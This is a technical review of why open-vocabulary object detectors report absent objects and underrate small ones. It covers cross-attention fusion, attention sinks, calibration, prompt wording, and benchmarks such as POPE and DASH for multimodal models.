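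Stage 3 keeps the 900 highest-ranked positions and sets no minimum score, so it keeps 900 even if nothing in the picture resembles a tractor. This would be harmless if they all scored low at the end. But they may not, because by stage 5 the dog's vector already contains information from the word "tractor", and the "tractor" vector contains information from the photograph of the dog.

Developers accept this complexity because fusion helps with descriptions. To find "the dog to the left of the fence", a detector has to relate several words to several places in the picture, and Ruis and colleagues consider late interaction ill-suited to that. According to *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026), YOLO-World has this weakness because it compresses each expression into a single text vector and so can't match the words for attributes, locations and relations separately.

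### Why the attention has to go somewhere

Cross-attention computes a weighted average. For image region i, the layer calculates a match score sᵢⱼ with each text token j, then turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

The region receives Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector that carries the content of token j. The layer normally adds this to the region's own features. Summing the weights over all tokens puts the same quantity above and below the line:

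Σⱼ wᵢⱼ = Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) = 1

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the weights unchanged, so a region that matches all the words badly can get the same weights as one that matches them all well. With a single token, the weight is exp(s)/exp(s) = 1 for any score s.

Suppose the photograph has a dog region and a lawn region, and each word is one token. Both regions have a match score of −2 with "tractor" and −2 with "piano". The match score with "grass" is −1 for the dog region and 3 for the lawn region. These scores are invented, but the weights follow from the formula.

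| Prompt | Weights for the dog region | Weights for the lawn region |
|---|---|---|
| tractor | tractor 1.00 | tractor 1.00 |
| tractor, piano | tractor 0.50, piano 0.50 | tractor 0.50, piano 0.50 |
| tractor, grass | tractor 0.27, grass 0.73 | tractor 0.01, grass 0.99 |

When the prompt is only "tractor", the dog region and the lawn region both place all their weight on a word that fits neither. Adding "piano" splits the weight between two words, but both describe absent objects. "Grass" fits the lawn, so when it is added, the lawn region receives almost no information about tractors, while the dog region receives a mixture of the prompt's words.

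This alone doesn't produce a false box, because the softmax fixes the proportions of the mixture but not how strongly it changes the region. A trained layer could make vⱼ small, or later layers could learn to discount it. To explain the false boxes, Ruis and colleagues hypothesize that later layers set the confidence scores by comparing how much information about each class the regions carry. When the prompt includes "grass", the tractor signal is weak compared with the lawn's strong grass signal. But when the prompt is only "tractor", the tractor signal is the strongest in the picture, however little it has to do with the dog.

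### What the evidence supports

The attention maps from LLMDet's first fusion layer largely match the formula's prediction. For the golden retriever and the prompt "tractor", almost all the image features put weight on "tractor", and much of that weight is on the dog. When the prompt also includes "grass", the grassy areas attend to "grass" instead. However, the maps cover only one photograph and one layer, and they don't show that the attention caused the box.

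Adding the name of something visible to the prompt usually removes the false tractor, but adding more absent objects doesn't reduce the number of false boxes. If only the weight on "tractor" mattered, adding "piano" should help too, since it halves that weight in the example. One explanation is that the false box changes its label from "tractor" to "piano" and so still counts as false. Ruis and colleagues report that when no class in the prompt is present, one of the absent classes gets picked.

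They also kept the prompt the same and pasted a small photograph of a tractor into the dog picture. The false "tractor" box on the dog disappeared, and the detector still labelled the dog correctly. They say this works well for prominent objects but not for small or hard-to-see ones, and they give no rates.

Forced attention alone can't explain this result. Pasting a tractor into the image adds no word to the prompt, so the dog region still has to spread its attention over the same words, yet the false box disappears. The result fits better with the hypothesis about later layers, since a real tractor gives them a much stronger signal than the dog does.

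In another experiment, Ruis and colleagues changed the attention directly. A fusion layer has several attention heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. The researchers disabled the heads that responded most to absent classes, or smoothed their output. This improved performance on prompts for absent objects, which is evidence that attention contributes to the errors, but it noticeably worsened detection of present objects.

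The correlation between false boxes and the number of medium-sized and large objects in the image (r = 0.34) is weaker evidence. A detector of any design has more things to mislabel when a picture contains more large objects, and Ruis and colleagues don't report the corresponding figure for late-interaction detectors.

### Training pictures that always contain something from the prompt

If the later layers do compare signals with each other, training is the likely reason. Ruis and colleagues point out that each training image contains at least one object named in the prompt. The detector can't discard irrelevant information in the fusion layers, but it only has to dilute that information until it scores lower than the object that is really there. Since training never includes an image without such an object, the detector is never penalised for what it does in that case.

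In *LLMDet*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made training prompts for images from detection datasets by joining class names into a string such as "chair. fork. cup. cow.", which can include absent objects alongside present ones. The other 744,000 of about 1.12 million images came with text about the image itself, either short descriptions or phrases extracted from a caption. When an image had several short descriptions, they merged some of them, partly to "increase negatives".

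"Negative" has a narrower meaning there than it does for a user. A phrase is negative for every box it doesn't describe, but a phrase taken from a description of the same picture normally describes something else in that picture. For example, when a detector learns that the woman at the sink isn't "dishes", the dishes are still in view. Fu and colleagues also discarded captioned images in which their labelling process found fewer than three boxes, so close to two thirds of LLMDet's training samples gave it little or no practice with objects absent from the picture.

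The problem extends beyond single nouns. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025), which covers phrases containing negation, notes that models trained to locate a described object act as if the object exists, so they have difficulty rejecting descriptions of absent objects.

### Attention sinks

If the fusion layers fail because the attention has no harmless token to go to, then adding such tokens should reduce false boxes without retraining. Ruis and colleagues tried this by adding *attention sinks*, extra tokens with no particular meaning, to the prompt. When the user types "tractor", the software appends, say, 24 sinks as if they were class names, runs the detector as usual, and discards every box labeled as a sink.

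In the earlier example, suppose a neutral token, or sink, has a match score of 1 with any region. With "tractor" and one sink in the prompt, the dog region's weights become 0.05 for "tractor" and 0.95 for the sink. With "dog" in the prompt instead, and a score of 4 for that word, the weights are 0.95 for "dog" and 0.05 for the sink. A good sink has to score higher than irrelevant words and lower than relevant ones. If the sink also scored 4, "dog" would get only half the weight.

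No kind of sink did this well for all the detectors. Random vectors worked best for Grounding DINO, and the average of all the word vectors in the text encoder's vocabulary worked best for GLIP and MM-Grounding DINO. Neither suited LLMDet, which did best with a string of brackets and parentheses. Ruis and colleagues suspect that training LLMDet alongside a language model made it sensitive to unfamiliar text, whereas brackets are common in sentences and don't refer to any object.

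Choosing a sink takes little testing, because results on 64 images from VOC, a small detection dataset, predicted well how each option would do on LVIS. For LLMDet Swin-T, 24 sinks worked best, though most of the benefit came from the first eight. Using more than the best number did not harm detection in any model. Trained sinks did no better than these simple choices and sometimes did worse.

The table shows AP on LVIS without and with sinks, at two limits on the number of false boxes per absent-object prompt and with no limit.

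| Detector | AP at a rate of 0.01 | AP at 0.25 | AP, no limit on false boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP Swin-T | 0.116 → 0.166 | 0.257 → 0.283 | 0.333 → 0.302 |
| Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.037 → 0.073 | 0.211 → 0.256 | 0.396 → 0.359 |
| MM-Grounding DINO Swin-T | 0.076 → 0.214 | 0.257 → 0.394 | 0.407 → 0.426 |
| LLMDet Swin-T | 0.045 → 0.223 | 0.258 → 0.400 | 0.464 → 0.448 |
| LLMDet Swin-B | 0.047 → 0.222 | 0.218 → 0.449 | 0.466 → 0.499 |
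| LLMDet Swin-L | 0.113 → 0.182 | 0.340 → 0.442 | 0.488 → 0.502 |

Adding sinks raised every detector's AP at both rate limits, 0.01 and 0.25. At 0.01, LLMDet Swin-T's AP rose almost fivefold. Grounding DINO gained much less, with its AP doubling to only 0.073, about a fifth of its AP with no limit. No detector with sinks reached OV-DINO's 0.274 at this limit. At 0.25, four of the six detectors beat OV-DINO's 0.336 with sinks, while only LLMDet Swin-L had beaten it without them.

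Sinks also remove some correct detections. With no limit on false boxes, AP fell for GLIP, Grounding DINO and LLMDet Swin-T, largely because correct boxes with low scores fell below the threshold. In one example, LLMDet lost one of several bicycles. The loss was larger on the version of POPE that Ruis and colleagues adapted for detectors, where LLMDet Swin-T's AP with no limit fell from 0.590 to 0.519. Its AP at a rate of 0.01 rose only from 0.177 to 0.202, though at 0.05 it rose from 0.278 to 0.417. Someone looking for faint or partly hidden objects might reasonably prefer to leave the sinks out.

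Sinks work well as a remedy for some detectors and modestly for others. They test the explanation less cleanly, because they change two things at once. They draw attention away from "tractor" in the fusion layers, and the new attention maps show almost no weight left on the word. But they also act as extra labels at the end, where a region closest to a sink gets that label and the software deletes its box. Miller and colleagues used nonsense words as decoys in this way, and that part of the benefit doesn't depend on fusion.

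A cleaner test would let the sinks take part in the attention but not in the labelling, or add them to a late-interaction detector, where they could only act as decoys. The results table includes neither test. Ruis and colleagues found some support for the attention account when they also tried adding sinks to the image features. These image sinks can improve performance on their own, but they were largely unnecessary once the prompt had good sinks. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the false boxes come mainly from image regions attending to words, and much less from words attending to image regions.

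### YOLO-World and OV-DINO also mix text and image

Ruis and colleagues define late-interaction detectors as ones that never fuse image and text features. YOLO-World and OV-DINO represent late interaction in their main results table, but neither fits this definition, because both use the text before the final comparison. In *OV-DINO*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) list a fusion module for both detectors, in the same table as the modules of GLIP and Grounding DINO. OWLv2 does fit the definition, and Ruis and colleagues name it among the models they tested, but it has no row in their main results table.

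What matters for the explanation is how they use it. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-World*, describe a module that multiplies each region's features by a single number:

X′ = X · σ(maxⱼ X·wⱼ)

Here X is the region's feature vector, wⱼ is the vector for word j, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. The module finds the word that fits the region best and multiplies the region's features by the sigmoid of that word's score. It has no softmax over the words, so their weights don't have to sum to 1. In the example, the dog region's best score is −2 when the prompt is "tractor", and σ(−2) is 0.12, so its features shrink to about an eighth of their size. Adding "piano" to the prompt doesn't change this. With "grass" in the prompt, a lawn region's features keep 95% of their size. This is close to the "none of the above" option that Grounding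 DINO lacks, since the features of a region that matches no word shrink and take in no content from the words.

YOLO-World also has a step in the other direction, in which each word's vector takes in information from 27 patches of the image. *Mamba-YOLO-World* (2024), which replaces both steps with a different module, confirms that this step is ordinary cross-attention. The softmax problem therefore does arise here, because the word "tractor" must take in something from a photograph of a dog. If Ruis and colleagues are right that this direction matters little, the problem should do little harm. Some versions of YOLO-World may also omit this step, since *Ref-YOLO-World* describes the text vectors as independent of the image.

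OV-DINO uses the text mainly to select image positions. It compares every position with the text, keeps the 900 best matches, as Grounding DINO does, and feeds their features into the decoder. The decoder's attention runs over image features only, so a candidate box can gain more information about the dog but none from the word "tractor". The detector then scores each box by its similarity to the text vector, which the image hasn't altered. Wang, Ren and colleagues chose this design partly because they thought Grounding DINO's approach would mix up the features of several objects of the same category in a single text vector.

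The label "early fusion" is therefore too broad. A narrower claim still holds, that false boxes become more common when image regions take in the prompt's content through a softmax over its words. Grounding DINO's feature enhancer works this way, and MM-Grounding DINO and LLMDet share its basic design. YOLO-World and OV-DINO don't work this way, and they keep over three quarters of their AP at a rate of 0.01. OWLv2, which has no fusion, did much better than Grounding DINO and LLMDet in the tests by Carion and colleagues.

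OmDet-Turbo is another fast detector that Ruis and colleagues class as early fusion. Its score also falls steeply, from 0.228 with no limit to 0.035 at a rate of 0.01. They report no results for it with sinks. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025), which used detectors to check the output of multimodal models, independently found that OmDet often identified objects that weren't in the images.

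### Could training explain the difference?

The detectors were also trained with different prompts. Cheng and colleagues trained YOLO-World on mosaics of four pictures, each with a list of up to 80 nouns that included every noun that applied to the four pictures and others drawn at random from the same dataset. OV-DINO's lists had up to 150 entries, with the random ones drawn from all the other data sources. Both detectors were therefore trained to reject unrelated names even on captioned pictures, whereas LLMDet's prompts for captioned pictures contained only phrases about the picture itself.

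The supply of clearly absent names during training is a serious rival explanation for the difference between the designs. A detector regularly trained on kitchen pictures with "tractor" in the list can learn to give "tractor" a low score. A match in every training picture can't explain the difference, because the lists in YOLO-World and OV-DINO also contained present objects. *OV-DQUO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that detectors trained on labels for only some categories gave lower scores to objects from the others. That result concerns objects that are present, but it shows that the choice of training labels alone can shift confidence.

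Ruis and colleagues reply that training on explicit negatives doesn't generalise, and their main evidence is the contrast between Grounding DINO's results on POPE and on LVIS. LLMDet's result weakens that argument, because the model loses most of its AP on POPE at a rate of 0.01 even though Fu and colleagues list COCO among its training data. Training on COCO therefore wasn't enough to give LLMDet whatever helped Grounding DINO on POPE.

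Separating the effects of design from those of training would require training two versions of one detector on the same pictures and prompts, with different ways of using the text. Wang, Ren and colleagues compare such a pair, OV-DINO with its own module and a version with Grounding DINO's type of fusion, but they studied ordinary accuracy rather than absent objects. Detectors without any fusion would make a better contrast than YOLO-World. *HDINO* (2026) names two, YOLOE and T-Rex2, which use text only to classify the finished boxes, and *WeDetect* is a third.

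SAM 3 shows that fusion doesn't have to lead to false detections. According to *CoCo-SAM3* (2026), which adapts the model to label every pixel, the vector for the prompted concept interacts with the image features inside the decoder, before the model produces its final output. But SAM 3 has a *presence token*, a separate output that estimates whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. Carion and colleagues trained it on both present and absent concepts, and the model multiplies the presence score by each box's score. If a box around a dog scores 0.80 for "tractor" and the presence score is 0.05, the final score is 0.04.

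Adding the presence token improved SAM 3's ability to tell present concepts from absent ones, and the model improved further when training used absent concepts only for the presence token and not for the box scores. The box scores then only have to locate the object, assuming it exists. Grounding DINO's training builds in much the same assumption, but SAM 3 has another score to correct for it when it is false.

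## Why are the same detectors underconfident about objects that are there?

Open-vocabulary detectors can draw the right box around a small object and still score it at about 0.1, so a user with a threshold of 0.3 never sees it. Some of this underconfidence is unavoidable, because any detector that is less than certain looks underconfident when we count only the objects that are present. The rest seems to depend on the object's size, the prompt's wording and the detector's training.

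### Classifiers and detectors err in different ways

In 2024, Miller and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of open-set errors in models prompted with text. They count an object as unknown if it is missing from the query set, whether or not it was in the training data. They run each image through a model twice, first with all the class names and then with only the names of classes absent from the image. They treat correct predictions from the first run as positives and all predictions from the second as negatives, and measure how well the score separates them.

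They tested seven detectors on COCO. They also tested six image classifiers, which pick one name for a whole picture, on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. One of the classifiers was CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. Many open-vocabulary detectors use parts of CLIP.

The classifiers gave many of their errors very high scores, so a threshold strict enough for 95% precision kept at most about 11% of their correct answers, compared with 16.3% to 48.5% for the detectors. With a threshold low enough to keep 95% of correct answers, the detectors' precision was only 6% to 22%, compared with 46% to 58% for the classifiers. Miller and colleagues conclude that the classifiers make overconfident errors and the detectors are underconfident when they are right, which is consistent with their histograms of the scores.

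The detectors' low precision is due in large part to the number of boxes they return. The classifier CLIP made 50,000 errors, one per picture, against 31,023 correct answers. The detector OV-DETR made 1,485,600 errors against 15,818 correct detections. It made exactly 300 errors per picture, which is presumably the most boxes its software returns. The published precision implies that a threshold that keeps 95% of the correct answers lets through about 69% of CLIP's errors but only 16% of OV-DETR's. By that measure, OV-DETR separates correct answers from errors better than CLIP does.

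Low scores on correct boxes also don't show that a detector is underconfident in the calibration sense, because even a perfectly calibrated detector gives some correct boxes low scores. The study shows that correct detections often score low, but it reports no calibration error, so it doesn't establish that those scores are too low.

Adding 100 nonsense decoys (random strings) to the query set raised OV-DETR's precision at 95% recall from 6% to 27%, but OV-DETR also lost 2,385 of its 15,818 correct detections, presumably because some objects matched a decoy better than their own name. The same decoys made another detector, ViLD, worse. ViLD also had the highest AP of the seven detectors and the poorest separation, so accuracy on ordinary tests did not predict separation here.

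### Scores rise with the size of the object

In *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, Soon and Hsieh (2026) later studied what the low scores depend on. They tested three detectors on 80 pictures from each of eight COCO categories, using prompts such as "a dog" and "a car". They called an object small if it covered less than 32 × 32 pixels and large if it covered at least 96 × 96. They then repeated the test for Grounding DINO with 1,816 objects from LVIS.

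| Detector and dataset | Mean score, small | Medium | Large | Correlation with log area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, COCO | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.520 | 0.58 |
| YOLO-World, COCO | 0.145 | not reported | 0.615 | 0.64 |
| OWL-ViT, COCO | 0.085 | not reported | 0.279 | 0.36 |
| Grounding DINO, LVIS | 0.110 | 0.167 | 0.301 | 0.37 |

In the fitted formula, the score rises by 0.064 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the area, so doubling an object's width and height adds about 0.09. On LVIS, the correlation was strongest for rare categories (0.49, compared with 0.39 for frequent ones).

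Detectors are worse at small objects, so a lower score for a small object isn't a bias in itself. In the same experiments, AP was 0.430 for small objects and 0.704 for large ones. Soon and Hsieh checked whether small objects score lower because something hides part of them, and found no correlation between their measure of occlusion and the score. They didn't separate the effect of size from the effects of background clutter, local resolution or the quality of the candidate boxes.

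### Testing the noise explanation

Soon and Hsieh explain the size effect by averaging. Suppose a region's feature vector is the mean of the features at its pixels, and each pixel's features consist of the true direction for the category, μ, plus random noise. Averaging over a pixels divides the variance of the noise by a, so a small region's vector points further away from μ. If θ is the angle between μ and the text vector, the expected score is approximately

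E[s | a] ≈ cos θ × (1 − κ / 2a),

where κ depends on the amount of noise. The score rises with area and levels off at cos θ.

We can roughly test this formula with the published means. We assume that typical small, medium and large objects measure 22 × 22, 55 × 55 and 200 × 200 pixels. We then fit the formula to the small and large means, see what it predicts for medium objects, and do the same with a straight line in the logarithm of the area.

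| Mean score for medium objects | COCO | LVIS |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | 0.317 | 0.167 |
| Noise formula | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Straight line in log area | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The noise formula wrongly predicts that scores recover most of their loss by medium size. Assuming different object sizes doesn't correct the error. To match the COCO means, medium objects would need less than 1.7 times the area of small ones. If small objects are typically 22 × 22 pixels, medium ones would have to be smaller than 29 × 29, which is below the lower limit of their group. Undoing the sigmoid function that turns similarities into scores only moves the COCO prediction to 0.46.

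The derivation also assumes that noise turns the vector only slightly, whereas the score falls by about two thirds, from 0.520 to 0.180. Noise may still contribute for the very smallest objects. But Soon and Hsieh present their logarithmic rule as an approximation to the noise formula, and the rule fits the data much better than the formula does.

### What survives without CLIP

Soon and Hsieh attribute the effects of size and wording to CLIP, which learned from whole pictures rather than regions. They treat the score as a cosine similarity in CLIP's feature space. That description doesn't fit Grounding DINO, which produced most of their results. According to *Grounding DINO*, the detector's text encoder is BERT, a language model trained on text alone, and its image encoder is a Swin Transformer.

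Grounding DINO's score comes from a plain dot product, which grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their alignment. The noise derivation, however, assumes that length can't affect the score. If large objects produce longer feature vectors, their scores could rise without any averaging of noise. The model's decoder also reads the image at a limited number of sampled points, so it doesn't average over all the pixels of an object.

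YOLO-World uses CLIP only to encode the text. OWL-ViT, the predecessor of OWLv2, relies most heavily on CLIP and has the weakest correlation between size and score. Its scores rise by about the same factor as the others' (3.3 from small to large objects, against 2.9 for Grounding DINO and 4.2 for YOLO-World). Neither comparison suggests that CLIP is the cause.

Detectors that take no text have a similar problem. Gilg, Teepe and colleagues (2021) found in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* that the same score corresponded to different chances of being correct for boxes of different sizes. They proved that this lowers expected AP, which is highest when detections are ranked by their chance of being correct. Calibrating each size group separately raised AP by up to 0.6 points out of 100. The gain was almost zero for detectors that propose boxes before classifying them,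 and smaller for large models than for small ones.

So the measured size effect survives, in three open-vocabulary detectors and two datasets, but the claim that CLIP makes it inevitable does not.

Training may also explain low scores. Grounding DINO is trained with *focal loss*, which reduces the penalty on predictions that are already nearly right. A correct box with score p has a loss of −(1 − p)^γ log p, and a false one has a loss of −p^γ log(1 − p). With the common setting γ = 2, the average loss is lowest at a score of about 0.69 for a box with a 90% chance of being right, and at about 0.31 for a box with a 10% chance. *End-to-End Multi-Object Detection with a Regularized Mixture Model* (2022) describes this pattern in two conventional detectors, with high scores underconfident and low scores overconfident.

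Focal loss could therefore explain modest scores on large, obvious objects. It doesn't explain the low scores that small objects get, because it should push low scores up.

### The wording of the prompt

The score for the same object can also fall by half when the prompt becomes more general. Soon and Hsieh kept the picture and the box fixed and prompted Grounding DINO with "a dog", "a pet", "an animal" and "an object", with similar series for the other seven categories. For large objects, the mean score fell from 0.403 for the category name to 0.194 for "an object".

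A second experiment varied size and wording together. Generic wording lowered the mean score from 0.409 to 0.187 for large objects and from 0.171 to 0.071 for small ones. Small objects lost slightly more in proportion (58% against 54%), so the two effects roughly multiply. A small object with a generic prompt scored about a sixth as high as a large one with a specific prompt. Soon and Hsieh instead read the smaller absolute drop for small objects as a floor effect, in which scores that are already low have little room to fall.

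Their explanation is that CLIP matches specific phrases closely to the right images and generic phrases weakly to all images. But they ran the wording test only on Grounding DINO, whose text encoder isn't CLIP. They also measured how generic each phrase was by its distance in CLIP's text space, and for three of the eight categories that distance didn't increase steadily along the series. A simpler explanation may be that training data seldom labels a dog "object".

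Either way, the result is evidence that the score isn't the probability that the phrase fits. Every dog is an animal, so "an animal" must be at least as likely as "a dog" to be true of the same box.

A broader term changes what the user is asking for, so *LexiDet-OVD* (2026), a benchmark for sensitivity to wording, keeps broader terms separate and bases its main measures of robustness only on synonyms, plurals and direct paraphrases. Soon and Hsieh's series contains only broader terms, so it doesn't show how much a synonym would change the score.

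Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a detector's scores on specialised images. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (Lundqvist, Ranario and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on cowpea flowers and reports that the same object can score 0.78 with one prompt and 0.15 with another. The paper calls Grounding DINO the least sensitive of the four, yet changing "a flower" to "flower" raised its AP from 0.15 to 0.29 on simulated images and from 0.04 to 0.17 on real ones. On the real images, OWLv2 found almost nothing with "a flower" (AP 0.001) but reached an AP of 0.350 with "a closed bud". The paper advises against using that prompt because in a real field it would also mark undeveloped flowers and other small green parts.

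### How large is the underconfidence?

Soon and Hsieh tested calibration on 56,630 detections with scores of at least 0.05. They report underconfidence in every size group, with a mean gap between confidence and precision of 0.384 for small objects and 0.205 for large ones. Yet the ECE they report for small objects is only 0.102.

The mean gap and the ECE must be weighted differently, because a mean gap weighted by the number of detections in each bin, as ECE is, could not exceed the ECE. The paper doesn't explain how it averages the gap, but it most likely counts every bin equally, however few detections the bin contains.

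For example, suppose 90% of the small-object detections fall in the lowest of ten bins, which has a gap of 0.07, and the other nine bins share the remaining 10% and have a gap of 0.42 each. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.105, while the plain average over bins is (0.07 + 9 × 0.42) / 10 = 0.385. The inputs are invented, but both results are close to the published values.

On this reading, the 0.384 mostly reflects the few small objects with high scores, and a typical small-object detection is off by about 0.10. The ranking also changes, because large objects (ECE 0.110) are slightly worse calibrated than small ones, and medium objects (0.079) are the best calibrated. Whether small objects are the worst calibrated therefore depends on which average we choose.

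### Why YOLO-World looks overconfident on LVIS

In 2025, Ingrisch, Rajanayagam and colleagues found the opposite in *Calibration of the Open-Vocabulary Model YOLO-World by Using Temperature Scaling*. They ran a large version of YOLO-World on 5,000 LVIS images, and it was overconfident in all ten confidence bins, with an ECE of 6.78%. About 75% of its predictions scored 0.1 or less.

The difference in prompts could produce this reversal even if the detectors were the same. Soon and Hsieh used pictures that contain the named object, whereas the LVIS test covers 1,203 classes, nearly all of them absent from any one picture. Every box for an absent class lowers precision.

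The rules for a correct box also differ. Ingrisch and colleagues let each annotated object match only one box, while Soon and Hsieh define correctness by overlap alone, so several boxes on one dog could all count as correct. LVIS annotators checked only some classes in each image, and Ingrisch and colleagues describe counting every unmatched box as false, which would include correct boxes around unlabelled objects. Some of the measured overconfidence is therefore probably an artefact.

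They then tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the detector's raw output by a constant T before the sigmoid turns it into a score. They chose T on other datasets. With T = 0.6, chosen on Open Images (601 classes), the ECE on LVIS fell to 2.31% and AP didn't change.

That improvement is of limited use because the detector remained overconfident at higher scores, where users set their thresholds. A T below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5, so a score of 0.10 becomes 0.025 and 0.80 becomes 0.91. This corrects the many weak boxes, which dominate the ECE because about 90% of predictions sat in the lowest bin after the change. The choice of calibration data also mattered. One value from Pascal VOC, which has only 20 classes, was T = 1.2, which raised the ECE to 9.45%.

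### One threshold cannot correct both errors

Developers usually respond to low scores by lowering the threshold. Soon and Hsieh calculated how low the threshold would have to be for the detector to find a given share of the objects in each size group.

| Size of object | Threshold to find 30% | To find 50% | To find 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.186 | 0.129 | 0.088 |
| Medium | 0.302 | 0.234 | 0.184 |
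| Large | 0.645 | 0.476 | 0.350 |

At a threshold of 0.35, the detector finds 70% of the large objects but well under 30% of the small ones. Setting the best threshold for each size group separately improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.102 for large objects but only 0.001 for small ones. Soon and Hsieh take this as proof that no threshold can recover the small objects. It could also mean that the shared threshold was already low enough for small objects, so changing it could improve the score only for large ones.

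The best threshold also varies between detectors and tasks. For cowpea flowers, Lundqvist and colleagues found the highest F1 at thresholds of 0.41 for SAM 3, 0.30 for Grounding DINO, 0.24 for YOLO-World and 0.10 for OWLv2. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) tuned its thresholds on LVIS and arrived at 0.15 for YOLO-World and 0.20 for OWLv2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep most of the flowers SAM 3 detects but discard nearly everything from YOLO-World and OWLv2.

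Soon and Hsieh also tried raising the scores of small objects directly. Their correction, which needs no labels, replaces each score s with s^(1/T), where T compares the spread of log scores in a size group with the spread for large objects. T was 1.28 for small objects, 1.06 for medium ones and 1 for large ones, so a small object's score of 0.129 becomes 0.20. In 79 cases where a picture held both small and large objects of one category, the ten highest-scoring boxes found 41.5% of the small objects present, up from 34.7%. The ECE for small objects roughly halved, to 0.047. But AP over all sizes fell from 0.500 to 0.476, because the correction raises the scores of false small boxes as well as correct ones.

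None of these experiments included prompts for absent objects, so they don't measure how many false boxes a threshold of 0.129 would let through on such prompts. Ruis and colleagues' LVIS results suggest there would be many, since false boxes were already common at a threshold of 0.25.

Suppose a detector gives 0.40 to a dog that it labels "tractor" and 0.13 to a real tractor at the far end of a field. Any threshold that keeps the real tractor also keeps the dog. Applying the same increasing function to every score doesn't help, because the dog still ranks above the tractor. Ranking them correctly requires information that the score doesn't contain, such as the size of the box or a presence score like SAM 3's.

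## How do GPT-4o and later multimodal models answer when asked for an absent object?

Most recent multimodal models reliably answer "no" when asked about an absent object unrelated to the scene. They make more mistakes when the object would fit the scene, and even more when the question assumes it is present.

Most of the evidence comes from open models. Only one of the tests below includes GPT-4o itself, and in that test the model had to name objects that are present. For absent objects, the closest figure is for the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which wrongly answered "yes" to 23% of the questions in a deliberately hard test.

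### POPE and its limits

POPE, the yes-or-no test that Ruis and colleagues adapted for detectors, dates from 2023. Half of its questions name an object that is present. The others name absent objects, chosen in one of three ways. For a photograph of a kitchen with an oven and a sink, they might be:

- Random: "Is there a zebra in the image?" The zebra is a random pick from the absent classes.
- Popular: "Is there a person in the image?" People appear in more COCO photographs than almost anything else.
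- Adversarial: "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" Refrigerators often appear in the same photographs as ovens and sinks.

The right answer is "no" each time, but a model that guesses from the setting will most likely get the refrigerator wrong. *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) separates results for present and absent objects. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

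| Model | Absent, random | Absent, popular | Absent, adversarial | Present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 (7B) | 73.8 | 62.0 | 54.8 | 92.9 |
| InstructBLIP (7B) | 83.1 | 70.0 | 65.2 | 84.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 88.6 | 81.7 | 68.8 | 90.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 (13B) | 95.6 | 89.6 | 81.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 89.3 | 82.5 | 79.3 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 97.5 | 92.9 | 89.1 | 84.6 |

Among absent objects, all six models did worst on adversarial ones. But Qwen2-VL was wrong more often about present objects than about any kind of absent object, so its overall POPE score mostly reflects missed objects rather than false detections.

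PaliGemma, a small open model from Google, is a more extreme case. It answered "yes" to only 137 of the 4,500 questions about objects that POPE labels as absent. When other researchers checked those 137 pictures by hand, they found the object in 35 and couldn't decide in 31, which leaves 71 clear errors, or 1.6% of the questions. PaliGemma's overall accuracy on POPE is 87.2%, which implies about 1,150 wrong answers out of 9,000. About seven in eight of its errors were therefore denials of objects that COCO lists as present, so a model could score below 90% without ever reporting an absent object.

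### DASH: searching for pictures that fool a model

The researchers who rechecked POPE did so while developing DASH, a search method presented at the ICCV conference in 2025. DASH looks through a huge collection of web images for pictures that make a particular model report an absent object. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that often go with the object but don't contain it. For "hummingbird", one is a bird feeder in a lush garden.
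2. In one version of the method, an image generator turns each description into a picture and adjusts it over 25 rounds. The adjustments raise the tested model's probability of answering "yes" while keeping the detector OWLv2's score for the object low.
3. The software retrieves similar real pictures from the web collection ReLAION-5B. It discards any picture in which OWLv2 gives the object a score above 0.1, and keeps those for which the tested model still answers "yes".
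4. It searches again around the successful pictures and groups the results by appearance.

The second step finds errors that people would be unlikely to test for. For "leopard", it started from a picture of cracks in a rock and ended with one of beads, and PaliGemma's probability of "yes" rose from 0.04 to 0.79. The model also wrongly answered "yes" for real photographs of beads.

The search found 5,079 pictures in which PaliGemma wrongly reported a ptarmigan, a type of bird. Many showed mountain landscapes, and the search's developers suspect that the model learned the word partly from places such as Ptarmigan Peak. A version of LLaVA-NeXT reported Baumkuchen, a German layered cake, in 111 pictures of fountain pens. COCO would not have revealed such errors. When the developers looked up the most similar COCO pictures for a sample of PaliGemma's errors, the model correctly answered "no" for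 all of them.

In DASH, rare objects produced more false reports than common ones. Ruis and colleagues found no such difference for detectors on LVIS, but they counted false boxes in a fixed set of pictures, while DASH counts the misleading pictures a search can find.

The filter lets some mistakes through. A hand check of pictures that had fooled PaliGemma found that 5.2% contained the object and 7.8% were ambiguous. For DASH-B, a fixed benchmark covering 70 objects, two people therefore confirmed that the object was absent from each picture meant to lack it. These pictures also fooled two stronger models, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The benchmark has an equal number of pictures that clearly show the object.

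| Model | POPE, overall accuracy | DASH-B, right on absent objects | DASH-B, right on present objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 77.0% | 95.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 88.7% | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.6% | 57.3% | 97.8% |
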